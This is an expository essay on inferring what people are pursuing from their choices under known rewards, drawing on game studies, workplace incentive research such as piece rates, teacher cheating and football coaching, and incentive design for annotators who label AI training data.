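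Part of this criticism applies less to known-reward tasks. Gneezy objects that artificial values can misrepresent what people really care about, which is a serious fault in a study of preferences. In a known-reward task, however, the payment is meant to replace those preferences temporarily. The point about interaction still applies in full, because a researcher who offers money without checking how it changes people's own motives may know less about which reward they are pursuing than before.

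The students in Gneezy and Rustichini's experiment who received a fixed fee whatever their score still answered more than half the questions correctly. Smith had allowed for this in 1980 with the idea of "game value", the satisfaction people get from a make-believe profit. If a higher score always feels better than a lower one, game value encourages the same behaviour as money and isn't a problem for the researcher. But Smith warned that results without real payment were more likely to vary with the experimenter, the participants and the difficulty of the task.

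## Why people pursue the score in games

Many people try hard for scores that earn them nothing. In about eight months, 1.2 million people played 10.9 million rounds of a four-in-a-row game on their phones, according to *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*. They played at their leisure and wanted to win even though they weren't paid.

Games have other advantages for known-reward tasks. The rules state what each move does and what counts as success, so the player and the researcher can both know the specified reward exactly. Little outside the game affects which move is best, whereas a manager's decision may depend on a conversation that nobody recorded. Players soon see the results of their choices, which corrects some misunderstandings. People also play the same game repeatedly, so each player supplies many choices under a single reward.

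In chess, researchers can even measure how good each choice was, because the best chess programs play far better than any person and their evaluations can be treated as close to the truth. *depth of satisficing* (2015), a blog post about modelling players' decisions, points out that players find these values hard to see. Researchers can therefore learn something about how a player thinks when the player misses the best move, as long as the player was trying to find it.

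### Taking up a goal in order to play

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits described playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers want the ball in the hole, but they accept rules against simply carrying it there because without those rules there would be no golf. On this account, anyone who is really playing golf is trying to get the ball into the hole.

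People can also follow the rules without playing in this sense, and Suits called such a person a trifler. In chess, a trifler might make only legal moves while trying to arrange the pieces in a pretty pattern. A researcher who assumes that everyone wants to win would think this person was terrible at chess.

The usual objection to Suits's definition is that it is too narrow. Ludwig Wittgenstein had argued that games share no single feature, only overlapping resemblances, and it is hard to find the goal or the unnecessary obstacle in ring-a-ring o' roses. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing games with a clear goal, but they can't assume that a task has one just because people call it a game. Some popular computer games let players build whatever they like and have no condition for winning.

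Another philosopher, C. Thi Nguyen, describes one reason people take up these goals in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). In "striving play", people try to win because they value the struggle. In the party game Twister, for example, the fun comes from falling over, but only if everyone is trying to stay up. Players care intensely about the goal for half an hour and then drop it when the game ends.

One can object that a goal held for the sake of something else isn't fully a goal. If people want an enjoyable struggle, they should throw away a large lead to keep the game interesting. Nguyen answers that a struggle absorbs people only if they put their larger purpose out of mind while they play. That seems right for many players, but a parent who lets a child win has kept the larger purpose in mind.

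Striving play also gives researchers a reason to trust a player's moves during a game more than their choices outside it. A striving player looks for the best move during a game but might refuse to read a strategy guide beforehand because it would spoil the contest. The score may therefore explain someone's moves well without explaining how they prepare, whom they play or when they stop.

### Planning depth in four-in-a-row

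Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used four-in-a-row to infer how far ahead people think. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4 × 9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers assumed that both players wanted to win and fitted a model of how each person chose their moves.

The model gives a position a quick score by counting features such as three pieces in a row. It then explores the most promising sequence of moves, updates the scores, and repeats, dropping moves that look bad. It makes mistakes because it adds random noise to the scores and sometimes leaves out a feature. Planning depth is the length of the best sequence it has found for both players when it stops.

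Fitting the model to a person's moves gives estimates of how much they value each feature, how often they overlook one and how far they search. In games between 40 people, the model predicted 41% of the moves that the researchers had held back. Its searches also correlated with how long players took over a move (0.35) and, in a separate group of ten, with where they looked on the board (0.54). The researchers hadn't used either measurement to fit the model, so these correlations are good evidence that people were searching in a broadly similar way to the model.

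Thirty people then played five sessions against computer opponents. By the end, they planned about one move deeper and overlooked fewer features. Their Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, rose by 90 points, enough to score about 63% against their former selves. The researchers attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Among 1,000 users of the phone app, planning depth rose by almost one move between games 1 to 20 and games 81 to 100.

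The increase in planning depth with practice is more reliable than the estimates of the depth itself. The model put most people's depth at four to six moves, which is more than players reported. It often keeps searching after its choice of move is fixed. With a more sensible stopping rule, the estimates were lower but still rose with practice.

The laboratory players earned $12 an hour whether they won or lost, so the study relied on them wanting to win. Most of them probably did, since they kept improving. But the model assumes that players want only to win, so someone who likes making rows of three would seem to overestimate how much those rows help them win. During their first 20 games, app users valued the features less accurately than laboratory players did in their first session (a correlation with the true values of 0.48, against 0.53). Van Opheusden and colleagues took this to mean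 that app users started with worse ideas about the game, but some of them may just have been trying things out.

Boredom could also affect the results. When people had 20 seconds for each move instead of 5, they planned further ahead but overlooked more features, and they played no better overall. Perhaps they had more to keep track of, or their minds wandered.

In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 302 novices play unfamiliar games from the same family, once each, for a bonus of $0.50 per win. They too assumed that players pursued the goal set by the rules. A model that looked only one step ahead best explained people's moves in 37 of 41 games, and it clearly outperformed a model that searched about five steps ahead.

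A well-designed puzzle can reveal planning more directly. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes a phone game in which players have to collect every gem on a grid without visiting any point twice. In some problems, always going to the nearest gem leads to a dead end, and players have to plan as many as eight gems ahead. Anyone who regularly solves these problems must be able to plan and want to succeed. A failure is harder to interpret because the player may have lacked foresight or interest.

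### Individual chess players' mistakes

Chess offers far more data about each person. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues started with Maia, a neural network that predicts the moves of players at a given strength. They then trained a separate copy for each of 400 players, using that player's games. These personal models predicted their players' moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best general model. For players with 40,000 games, accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

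Given 100 games by one of 400 players, the models also identified the player correctly in 98.3% of cases, and in 98.9% when they used only the player's blunders. McIlroy-Young and colleagues defined a blunder as a move that reduces the player's estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. A simpler method based only on how much each move worsened the player's position was right at most 1.4% of the time. People evidently differ much more in which mistakes they make than in how large those mistakes are.

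Predicting moves in this way doesn't require knowing the reward, but when the researchers call a move a blunder, they assume that the player wants to win. A player who keeps giving up a knight to start a wild attack may overestimate the attack, or may know that it's unsound and enjoy it anyway. The personal model would learn the habit equally well in both cases, so its accuracy can't show whether the habit is an error or a preference.

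Even a chess player who only wants to win may deliberately make a bad move to save time. McIlroy-Young and colleagues left out the fastest games, in which each side can have as little as 15 seconds, partly because players sometimes do this. Running out of time loses the game, so these moves can be sensible, even though a measure of move quality that ignores the clock counts them as mistakes.

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied positions that computers have solved completely and found that blunders depended on the player's skill, the time available and the difficulty of the position. A simple measure of difficulty is the share of legal moves that are blunders. This is also how often a player moving at random would blunder, so it shows how a player who didn't care might do.

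The earlier personal models of McIlroy-Young and colleagues needed about 5,000 games per player, and with only 1,000 they did worse than the general model. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Learning to Imitate with Less* that 5,000 games would take 1,000 hours to play. Fewer than 1% of players on the chess site Lichess have played that many, and those who have may care about chess in unusual ways. Tang and colleagues start from a model that has learned the habits of many frequent players, and adapt it to a new person with just 20 games. This raised accuracy from 51.4% to 53.2%, so researchers can now study much more typical players.

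### Winning, rating, points and enjoyment

Even people who take a game seriously may be pursuing different rewards. Suppose two chess players have equal ratings, and one of them can either force a draw or start an attack that wins 45% of the time and otherwise loses. In the Elo system,

change in rating = K × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The expected result between equal players is ½, and K sets how quickly ratings change. The table uses K = 10 and a tournament that awards three points for a win and one for a draw.

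| What the player wants | Draw | Attack | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win this game | 0% chance | 45% chance | Attack |
| A higher rating | No change | −0.5 on average | Draw |
| Tournament points | 1 | 1.35 on average | Attack |
| An enjoyable game | Depends on the player | Depends on the player | Unknown |

An analyst who assumes that this player wants a higher rating will see the attack as a mistake or a sign of overconfidence, but the attack is the right choice if the player only wants to win the game.

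Ratings have a bigger influence between games. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* explains that Lichess keeps separate ratings for different speeds of play. Someone protecting a high rating at one speed can switch to another or stop playing. Anderson and Green's study of online players, *Personal Bests as Reference Points* (2018), found that people try harder when they are just short of their best rating and are less motivated once they have beaten it. The value of another rating point evidently depends on how a player's current rating compares with their best.

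*Personal bests and gender* (2024) examined 22 million official games by more than 250,000 people. Men and women behaved very differently around their personal bests, in how well they played and in whether they kept competing. A researcher therefore can't correct for the desire to beat a personal best with the same adjustment for everyone.

### When players want something besides the score

Golf provides a simple test of whether people pursue the score alone. Every stroke adds one to a golfer's total, so holing a ten-foot putt saves the same number of strokes whatever happened earlier on the hole. But golfers also compare themselves with par, the number of strokes a good player should need. *Loss Aversion and Learning in Professional Golf Putting* reports that Korean professionals hole 46% of ten-foot putts when they need them for par, but only 27% when holing them would put them one stroke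 under par. They seem to try harder to avoid a bad result than to get a good one.

The true effect is probably much smaller than 19 percentage points, because a golfer putting for par has often just missed another putt on the same green and seen how the ball rolls. When Devin Pope and Maurice Schweitzer compared similar putts by American professionals, they found a gap of about 2 points. Even so, golfers playing for large prizes seem to care about something that doesn't affect their score.

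Chess players may also care who their opponent is. Gerdes and Gränsmark (2010), in *Strategic Behavior across Gender*, analysed 1.4 million games between expert players and found that men chose more aggressive strategies against women than against men, even though this reduced their chances of winning. The men may have had a private motive, wanting to beat a woman in style, or they may have wrongly believed that aggression would work better against women. We can't tell which from the moves alone.

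Some players mainly want to avoid embarrassment. In an exercise game that researchers ran in several schools, children could remove their names from the leader-board. *Understanding the Importance of Context* describes a boy, Simon, who asked to come off the board and worked hard to keep his points private. He asked to go back on when he decided he had the most points in the class, though he was in the bottom quarter of his school. Other children aimed for personal bests or didn't care about the leader-board.

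Collins and colleagues could compare enjoyment with money. Their players could offer each other draws, and only a win earned the $0.50 bonus. Anyone who cared only about the bonus should have played on while they had any chance of winning, yet players accepted 83 of the 142 draws offered. Some of these games were probably heading for a draw anyway, and players may have wanted to save time. In an exploratory analysis, players with slightly worse prospects were still willing to refuse a draw if people considered the game fun.

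People's motives can also differ a lot within one game. In *Adolescents infer latent motives to build generalizable models of others’ behavior*, researchers compared the choices of 127 people aged 10 to 20 with four possible motives. Only 16 people's choices fit maximising expected value. Another 20 avoided risk, 16 were greedy and 12 were cooperative. The other 63 didn't fit any of the four, perhaps because they mixed several motives or chose carelessly.

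Exploration is harder to classify. Someone who tries a strange opening may lose today but win more often next month. If the analyst treats each game as a separate task, the opening looks like a mistake, although it may be a good way to score higher over the year. Other players try new openings because they are tired of the old ones.

### Paying people to play altered arcade games

Researchers can use practice and payment to strengthen the interest a game already creates. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues did this with 15 Atari arcade games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). They had found that software agents often did much worse on simpler versions of a game, and wanted to know whether people would too. They told participants to maximise their score, and each person played one game in three phases.

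| Phase | Version | Length | Counted towards the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Original | 10–15 minutes | No |
| First test | Original | 15 minutes | Yes |
| Second test | Altered | 15 minutes | Yes |

Participants received £7 for completing the session in good faith, and up to £3 more for their scores in the two tests. Unpaid practice gave them a chance to explore and satisfy their curiosity before their choices counted. The bonus depended on the scores themselves, not the change between them. If it had rewarded improvement, people could have earned more by playing badly in the first test.

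The payment screen warned people that they might lose the £7 if they left the game idle, but it didn't say how much each point was worth. Participants therefore couldn't tell whether a difficult manoeuvre would earn them 20p or nothing. The bonus gave them a reason to try, but not the exact incentives that Smith's theory requires.

People's average scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. In *Freeway*, where a chicken scores a point each time it crosses a road, the average doubled from 18 to 36 when the cars stopped moving. One exception was *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the average fell from 997 to 674 in a new maze. Most players' scores had already slipped a little between practice and the first test, and Blüml and colleagues suspect this stressful game tired the players out. They also suggest people may have learned safe routes that didn't work in the new maze. A researcher who ignored tiredness could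 attribute the whole drop to what people had learned.

The analysis included 128 of the 160 people who finished. The researchers removed people who had clearly stopped playing, had technical problems or had incomplete sessions. These criteria would not exclude someone who kept playing half-heartedly.

Another of the games, *Kangaroo*, shows why telling people to maximise the score matters. The player is a mother kangaroo trying to reach her baby, but she also earns points by punching monkeys and collecting fruit. Blüml and colleagues note that software agents put fighting ahead of the rescue, and regard this as a departure from what people want. But the agents were pursuing the score. A person who hurries past the monkeys may be giving up points to follow the story.

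### How to judge a particular game

A game can be a good known-reward task in one setting and a poor one in another, so the table lists features a reader can check.

| Feature | The score is a better guide when … | The score is a worse guide when … |
|---|---|---|
| Choice to play | People play willingly and can stop | People are sitting out a paid session |
| Stage of play | They have practised and aren't tired | They are still exploring or have had enough |
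| What success means | One result matters | Wins, ratings, points and a story compete |
| Audience | Nobody else sees the result | Friends, rivals or a leader-board do |
| Cost of other motives | Playing for fun or style loses a lot of points | It loses hardly any |
| Choices studied | Moves within a game | Whom to play, how to prepare and when to quit |

By these standards, Reddy and colleagues' *Lunar Lander* study did fairly well on practice but poorly on having a single measure of success, because its reward combined a safe landing with several smaller penalties.

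Researchers can also measure how much a particular motive matters, for example by offering players a choice between a dull move that certainly wins and an exciting one that wins 90% of the time, with both chances shown on the screen. Someone who understands the odds and regularly chooses the exciting move is giving up 10 percentage points in their chance of winning for the excitement. If the same person later makes a slightly worse but more exciting move, the researcher shouldn't treat it as evidence of a false belief unless it lowers their chance of winning by more than 10 points.

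## Why measured goals work less well in ordinary jobs

A chess game ends within a few hours with a result everyone can see, but teaching has no such result. A test can show whether pupils have learned to add fractions, but not whether they have become more curious, and some effects of good teaching appear only years later. A pupil's progress also depends on parents and other teachers. Most teachers have their own ideas about what is worth teaching.

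Nobody can fully measure good work, so an employer who wants to reward it has to use a proxy measure, a score that stands in for the real goal. The specified reward may then differ from what the employer hopes for, and the worker may pursue something different from both. In chess, checkmate is the goal of the game, so a researcher only has to ask whether the player wants it.

### Paying for one task out of two

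Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. A worker puts effort t₁ into a measured task and t₂ into an unmeasured one. The employer sees t₁ with some random error and pays a fixed wage β plus a bonus α for each unit of measured effort. Leaving aside any dislike of uncertain pay, the worker maximises

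αt₁ + β − C(t₁ + t₂)

where C is the personal cost of the work. In the simplest version, this cost depends only on the total effort, so the worker doesn't mind which task they do. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people like working up to a point. Someone on a fixed wage will still do a reasonable amount, and will divide it however the employer asks.

Suppose a teacher will happily work 8 hours a day for a fixed salary. Beyond that, work becomes steadily more tiresome, and the teacher would want $10 an hour to keep working after 9 hours and $20 an hour after 10. The school can measure time spent on basic skills, through test scores, but not time spent on discussion. Pupils need both, so we'll say the value of the teaching is the hours spent on basic skills multiplied by the hours spent on discussion.

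| Bonus per hour of basic skills | Hours of basic skills | Hours of discussion | Value of the teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| $10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| $20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A bonus for test scores makes the teacher work longer and raises the scores, but the teaching becomes worthless. An hour of basic skills now pays more than an hour of discussion and is no harder, so the teacher spends no time on discussion. A penalty for teaching basic skills would also fail, because the teacher would stop teaching them. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best whenever the work has no value without the unmeasured task, even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

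Real teachers usually enjoy some discussion and won't abandon it for a small bonus. A more general version of the model allows for this. If we choose units so that the cost of an extra hour on either task rises at a rate of 1, the best bonus is

α = (B₁ − cB₂) / (1 + rσ²(1 − c²))

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively, and c is how much working on one task adds to the burden of the other. The denominator makes the bonus smaller when the worker dislikes risk (r) and the measure is noisy (σ²).

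Suppose there is no noise and an extra hour of either task is worth $10. If the tasks don't affect each other, the best bonus is $10. If they compete for the teacher's energy and c is 0.5, it falls to $5. If they help each other and c is −0.5, it rises to $15. If c is 0.5 and an extra hour of discussion is worth $30, the best bonus is −$5, so the school would do better to slightly discourage test preparation.

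Holmstrom and Milgrom use the model to explain why home improvement contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and commercial building contracts often include such rewards. Commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work, whereas a homeowner who pays for speed may get careless work. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that these rewards may also be rare because homeowners often change their plans, which would void any deadline.

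The pay arrangement that is best for an employer can make it harder for a researcher to infer what an employee thinks. A teacher offered a large bonus for test scores pursues something close to the specified reward, so a researcher could use their behaviour to infer which exercises they think raise scores. But if the researcher assumed the teacher's goal was the pupils' whole education, skipping discussion would suggest that the teacher thinks it is useless. A fixed salary may produce better teaching, but the researcher must then guess how the teacher weighs the school's requests against private motives.

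Steven Kerr described many real cases in a 1975 article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Universities hope for good teaching but promote people mainly for research. American soldiers in the Second World War could go home once the war was won, while those in Vietnam could go home after a fixed tour of duty. So a soldier who mainly wanted to get home had a personal reason to help win the Second World War, but in Vietnam the same wish gave him more reason to avoid danger until his tour ended.

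Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals. A university may want both research and teaching, and may reward one while relying on professors' own motives for the other. On this view, a researcher can't infer either an employer's goals or a worker's from the pay scheme.

### Piece rates for windscreens

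Paying by output can work well when output is nearly the whole job. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, studied Safelite, the largest American installer of car glass, as it moved its workers from hourly wages to piece rates in 1994 and 1995. Installers then earned about $20 for each piece of glass, and were guaranteed about $11 an hour if they installed too few to earn that much. The company's records covered 3,707 installers over 19 months, most of whom worked under both systems.

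Average output rose from 2.69 to 3.23 pieces a day. Demand for car glass varies with the weather, so Lazear adjusted for the month and year and estimated a gain of 36%. Comparing each installer's output with their own earlier output gave a gain of about 20%. The published version, Lazear (2000), reports an overall gain of 44%. Most of the difference between the 36% and 44% estimates is probably because the 36% was a difference in logarithms, which corresponds to an ordinary increase of 43%.

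The rest of the gain came from changes in who worked there. After the switch, the most productive installers became less likely to leave than the others, and new recruits seemed more productive once Lazear allowed for their inexperience. Paid sick leave fell by almost 60% because people who took a lot of it left and people who took less replaced them. Individual installers took about as much as before. A researcher who looked only at the averages might have thought piece rates had changed installers' attitudes to sick leave.

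Working faster didn't ruin quality, because bad work was easy to trace. A badly fitted windscreen usually broke soon afterwards, and the installer responsible had to buy new glass and fit it unpaid. Safelite also gave some repairs to a randomly chosen colleague, who did them unpaid and knew who had done the bad work.

For fast installers, the specified reward was therefore fairly close to the company's goal, and their extra output suggests that they pursued the reward. The behaviour of slower installers is harder to interpret, because many installers ended up on the guaranteed wage, where one more windscreen often earned them nothing. They may have worked just hard enough to keep their jobs. Safelite's new managers may also have changed other things at the same time, but comparing the same people under both systems makes it unlikely that those changes explain the whole effect.

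### Teachers who changed the answers

Test scores leave out far more of a teacher's job than a count of windscreens leaves out of an installer's, and they are easier to fake. In 1996, Chicago's public school system began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national standard in reading. It also started making pupils in some grades repeat the year if they scored too low.

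In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for cheating by teachers and administrators in eight years of test answers. One warning sign was a large rise in a class's scores that disappeared the following year. Another was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many weak pupils giving identical answers to a run of hard questions. The two signs are almost unrelated in honest classes, so few honest classes show both. Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5% of classrooms each year.

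They could check their method in 2002, when the city retested more than 100 classrooms under conditions that made cheating impossible. In the classes they considered most likely to have cheated, the gain in reading over the previous year fell from 28.8 points to 12.6. In classes with large gains but no suspicious answers, it rose slightly, from 20.6 to 21.1, so the method could evidently distinguish good teaching from cheating.

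Cheating increased in low-scoring classes after the new policies, but not in average or high-scoring ones. On the strictest definition, it occurred in 1.1% of cases overall. Each policy raised the rate by roughly half a percentage point in a class one standard deviation below average. Cheating rose even though the city hadn't yet closed and restaffed any elementary school on probation.

The teachers who cheated altered fewer answers for pupils whose scores didn't count in the official results. They cheated most for pupils somewhat below the national average, who could lift the school over the threshold by scoring a little higher. They were apparently trying to raise the number of pupils above the threshold, rather than learning or even the average score.

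Most classrooms showed no sign of such cheating, so the same incentive led different teachers to pursue different rewards. Jacob and Levitt's method also can't detect every response to the policies, and would probably have missed a teacher who gave pupils extra time. A researcher who treated the official scores as a measure of teaching skill would have ranked some of the cheats among the best teachers in the city.

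### A fine for late parents

An incentive can also change what people think they owe each other. In *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. When parents came after the 4 p.m. closing time, a teacher had to wait with the child. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

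| Late pick-ups per centre each week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations, and the difference between them matters for inferring how people think.

Parents may have wanted the same things as before but changed their internal model of what would happen if they were late. Their contract didn't mention lateness, so they might have feared that a centre would eventually expel the child of a parent who was often late. They could infer from the small fine that nothing worse would happen, and dropping it gave them no reason to start worrying again.

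Or the parents' motives may have changed. They might have felt guilty about imposing on a kind teacher until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. That service was cheap compared with a babysitter, who charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour. This would explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed only if parents still saw the extra time as a service.

Gneezy and Rustichini say their data can't rule out either explanation. Some centres could test them by announcing, without introducing a fine, that they will never expel a child for lateness. If parents then came late more often, that would suggest the original result came from a change in beliefs, while no increase would favour guilt as the explanation.

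In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described a similar situation to people in online surveys and asked how they would behave. A fine reduced the lateness people expected of themselves, and the researchers didn't find the predicted change in moral attitudes. The surveys cast some doubt on how general the effect is. But people imagining a day-care centre don't have a real teacher to feel guilty about, and parents may not foresee how a fine will affect them. The original experiment measured actual behaviour, but in only ten centres in one part of one city.

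### Why do football coaches kick so often?

In American football, a team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. If the first three fall short, the team usually kicks. It can try for a field goal, worth three points, or punt, which gives the ball to the opponents but pushes them back. It can also "go for it" and use the fourth down to try to gain the remaining yards, but if it fails, the opponents take over where the play ended.

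Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, a paper published in a journal the following year, compared coaches' choices with those that would give their teams the best chance of winning. Romer used records of 732 professional games to estimate V, the average number of points by which a team in each situation will go on to outscore its opponents. As in the Bellman equation for an individual's choices, each value depends on the next one:

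V(now) = average of [net points scored before the next situation ± V(next)]

The sign is plus if the team keeps the ball and minus if the opponents get it. Romer used only the first quarter of each game, when so much is left to play that scoring more points is almost the same goal as winning. Teams rarely went for it on fourth down, so Romer estimated their chances of success from third-down plays.

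Consider a team two yards from the opponents' goal line. A field goal is almost certain to succeed, but the team then has to kick the ball to the opponents, which costs it 0.6 points on average. The field goal is therefore worth 2.4 points, and a touchdown about 6.4. If the team goes for a touchdown and fails, the opponents start in a terrible position, which is worth roughly 1.5 points to the team that failed. With a probability p of scoring, going for it is worth

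6.4p + 1.5(1 − p)

This is more than 2.4 if p is above about 18%. The actual chance was about 43%, and Romer calculated that going for it would raise the team's chance of winning by about 3 percentage points. Teams in the data faced this choice nine times and kicked every time.

Aaron Schatz, who edited a football statistics site, told Scientific American that if teams went for it more often, opponents would defend differently and the success rate would change. This might weaken Romer's case where the options are close. But at the two-yard line, the success rate would have to fall by more than half before kicking became the better choice.

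#### A mistake or a different goal

If coaches want only to win, they must be misjudging the choice. Romer suggested that they may rely on "experience and intuition rather than formal analysis" (quoted on the blog A View from the Beach, 2011). Romer also considered that they might want something else. Marginal Revolution's *Do football coaches maximize returns?* (2006) quotes the suggestion that coaches care about how their chance of winning changes during the game, and dislike a fall more than they enjoy a rise.

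Coaches may also be protecting their jobs. People tend to blame a coach when an unusual gamble fails, but not when a conventional kick leads to a slow defeat. The writer Michael Lewis, quoted in Notre Dame Magazine's *Far Afield*, called going for it "a risky career move". Romer notes that coaches earned about $3 million a year and that more than 20% of them lost or left their jobs annually. He gives this as a reason to expect coaches to try hard to win, but the figures also show how much a coach could lose from one conspicuous failure.

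The two-yard line shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Suppose the blame for a failed attempt makes a coach as unhappy as a drop of L percentage points in the chance of winning. The attempt fails 57% of the time, so the blame outweighs its 3-percentage-point advantage if L is more than about 5. The coaches kicked all nine times, as we would expect if they thought the chance of a touchdown was below 18%. We would expect the same if they knew it was 43% but would give up slightly more than 5 percentage points in their chance of winning to avoid the blame.

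A researcher who wants to separate the explanations needs evidence of another kind. The table shows what each would predict in its pure form.

| Evidence | The coach misjudges the choice | The coach is protecting a job | The coach hates to see the chance of winning fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private estimates of the odds | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Choices after getting a secure long contract | Still kicks | Goes for it more | Still kicks |
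| Choices after privately seeing a calculation they trust | Goes for it more | Still kicks | Still kicks |

A rough version of the last test has already happened. Lewis wrote for ESPN in 2006 that Romer's paper had been on the internet for more than four years, and Bill Belichick, one of the most successful coaches, admitted to reading it. Yet Scientific American reported that teams went for it about as often in 2006 as in 2002. This counts against the idea that coaches just hadn't seen Romer's calculations. But many coaches doubted that an economist's averages applied to their own teams, so they may have seen the calculations without trusting them. If coaches go for it more once fans and journalists accept the calculations, that won't settle the matter either, because public acceptance also reduces the blame for failing.

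Later studies have strengthened the finding that coaches kick too often. *What was lost?* used 13 years of data to match teams that went for it with similar teams that didn't, and estimated that a more aggressive strategy would have won each team about 0.4 more games a year. A coach could easily fail to notice a loss that small, about one win every two and a half years, or could accept it to keep a job.

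*Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) tries to infer the coaches' goals directly, using inverse optimisation to find the attitude to risk that best explains their choices. This suits coaches who dislike risk, but if some of them misjudge the odds, the method will record their mistakes as caution. The paper also mentions evidence that coaches react more strongly to failures than to successes, which makes their decisions worse later in the game. Either poor learning or fear of a second public failure could explain this.

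We can therefore be fairly confident that coaches weren't maximising their chance of winning, but much less confident about why. Professional football has clear results, excellent records and very large rewards for success, which make it much easier to study than most jobs.

### Remedies and their costs

An employer can add more measures. Safelite paid installers for speed and charged them for breakages, which covered most of what it wanted from them. But each measure costs money to collect, and Safelite relied on an expensive computer system that it had bought for other purposes. The employer also has to decide how much each measure counts. If workers don't know the weights, or don't believe them, a researcher also has to infer what workers think the weights are.

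Managers can judge the parts of a job that numbers miss. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises much of the research on accounting and management control for concentrating on incentive pay and neglecting other ways companies influence their employees. A good manager may notice, for example, that a teacher's pupils have become more curious. But the teacher then has a reason to impress the manager, who may have favourites or see only a few lessons. Relying on a manager's judgement also makes the job much less useful as a known-reward task, because nobody can write down the specified reward exactly.

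Weaker incentives reduce the temptation to neglect unmeasured work. Helper, Kleiner and Wang note that piece rates have become less common in manufacturing in recent decades. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where independent owners kept at least 90% of their restaurant's sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profit. The managers had less reason to chase quick sales at the expense of the restaurant's long-term value. But weaker incentives also reduce effort. Safelite's installers produced about a fifth more when the company paid them by the piece. Weak incentives also fail the laboratory condition of dominance, which leaves more room for private motives.

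Employers can partly make up for weak incentives with rules, such as a ban on personal phone calls. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, strict rules make most sense where performance is hard to measure, and they use this to explain rigid bureaucracies. An employer may even do best to ban a more valuable activity and allow a less valuable one, if workers would spend too long on the first.

The remaining option is to divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer with two identical workers does best by giving one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure. The employer can then offer the first worker strong incentives without causing the second worker's tasks to be neglected. For example, one teacher might teach basic skills and be paid by results, while another leads discussions on a fixed salary.

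This suits researchers too, because a narrow job with a reliable measure comes closest to a known-reward task. But one can't always separate the tasks, since the same person has to fit a windscreen both quickly and well. Even when a job is made up of small, countable pieces, such as labelling data for AI systems, the quality of the work may be expensive to check.

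## Setting goals for people who label, judge and test AI systems

Companies that build language models pay people, called annotators, to compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The instructions set a standard, such as "more helpful" or "less harmful", and the company trains its model on the choices. An annotator paid a flat rate per comparison earns the same for a careful choice as for a random one.

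The company usually has no answer key to check people's choices against. Two thoughtful people can disagree about which answer is more helpful, so an unexpected choice may be honest. The company can't tell who did good work from the finished model either, because training mixes many people's choices with data from other sources, some of it produced by AI. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, cite estimates that noise affects more than 20% of the labels in many of these data sets.

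### Care that the employer can't see

Liu, Wang and their co-authors model annotation as a contract between an employer and a worker. The annotator thinks carefully about a share η of the questions and tosses a coin for the rest. If a proportion p of the population would prefer answer A to answer B, the annotator chooses A with probability

ηp + (1 − η)/2

The annotator picks η to maximise the value of their pay minus the burden of being careful, which grows faster as η approaches 1. The company wants a high η for as little pay as possible. It can't observe η, so it has to base the pay on some kind of check.

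The obvious check is to have an expert answer some of the same questions. But if 70% of people prefer A, careful annotators choose it 70% of the time, and annotators who are careful on only 80% of questions still choose it 66% of the time. The proposed alternative is to slip some questions in twice and see whether the annotator gives the same answer both times. In either case, the probability that the two answers agree is

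(1 + cη)/2

where c measures how informative the check is. For the expert, c is the average of (2p − 1)(2q − 1), where q is the probability that the expert prefers A. For repeated questions, c is 1 − δ, where δ is a small allowance for careful people who change their minds. The table assumes that the expert is as divided as everyone else and that δ is 2%.

| Check | Agreement if always careful | Agreement if careful on 80% of questions |
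|---|---|---|
| Expert, on questions that split people 70/30 | 58% | 56% |
| Expert, on questions that split people 95/5 | 91% | 82% |
| Same question twice | 99% | 89% |

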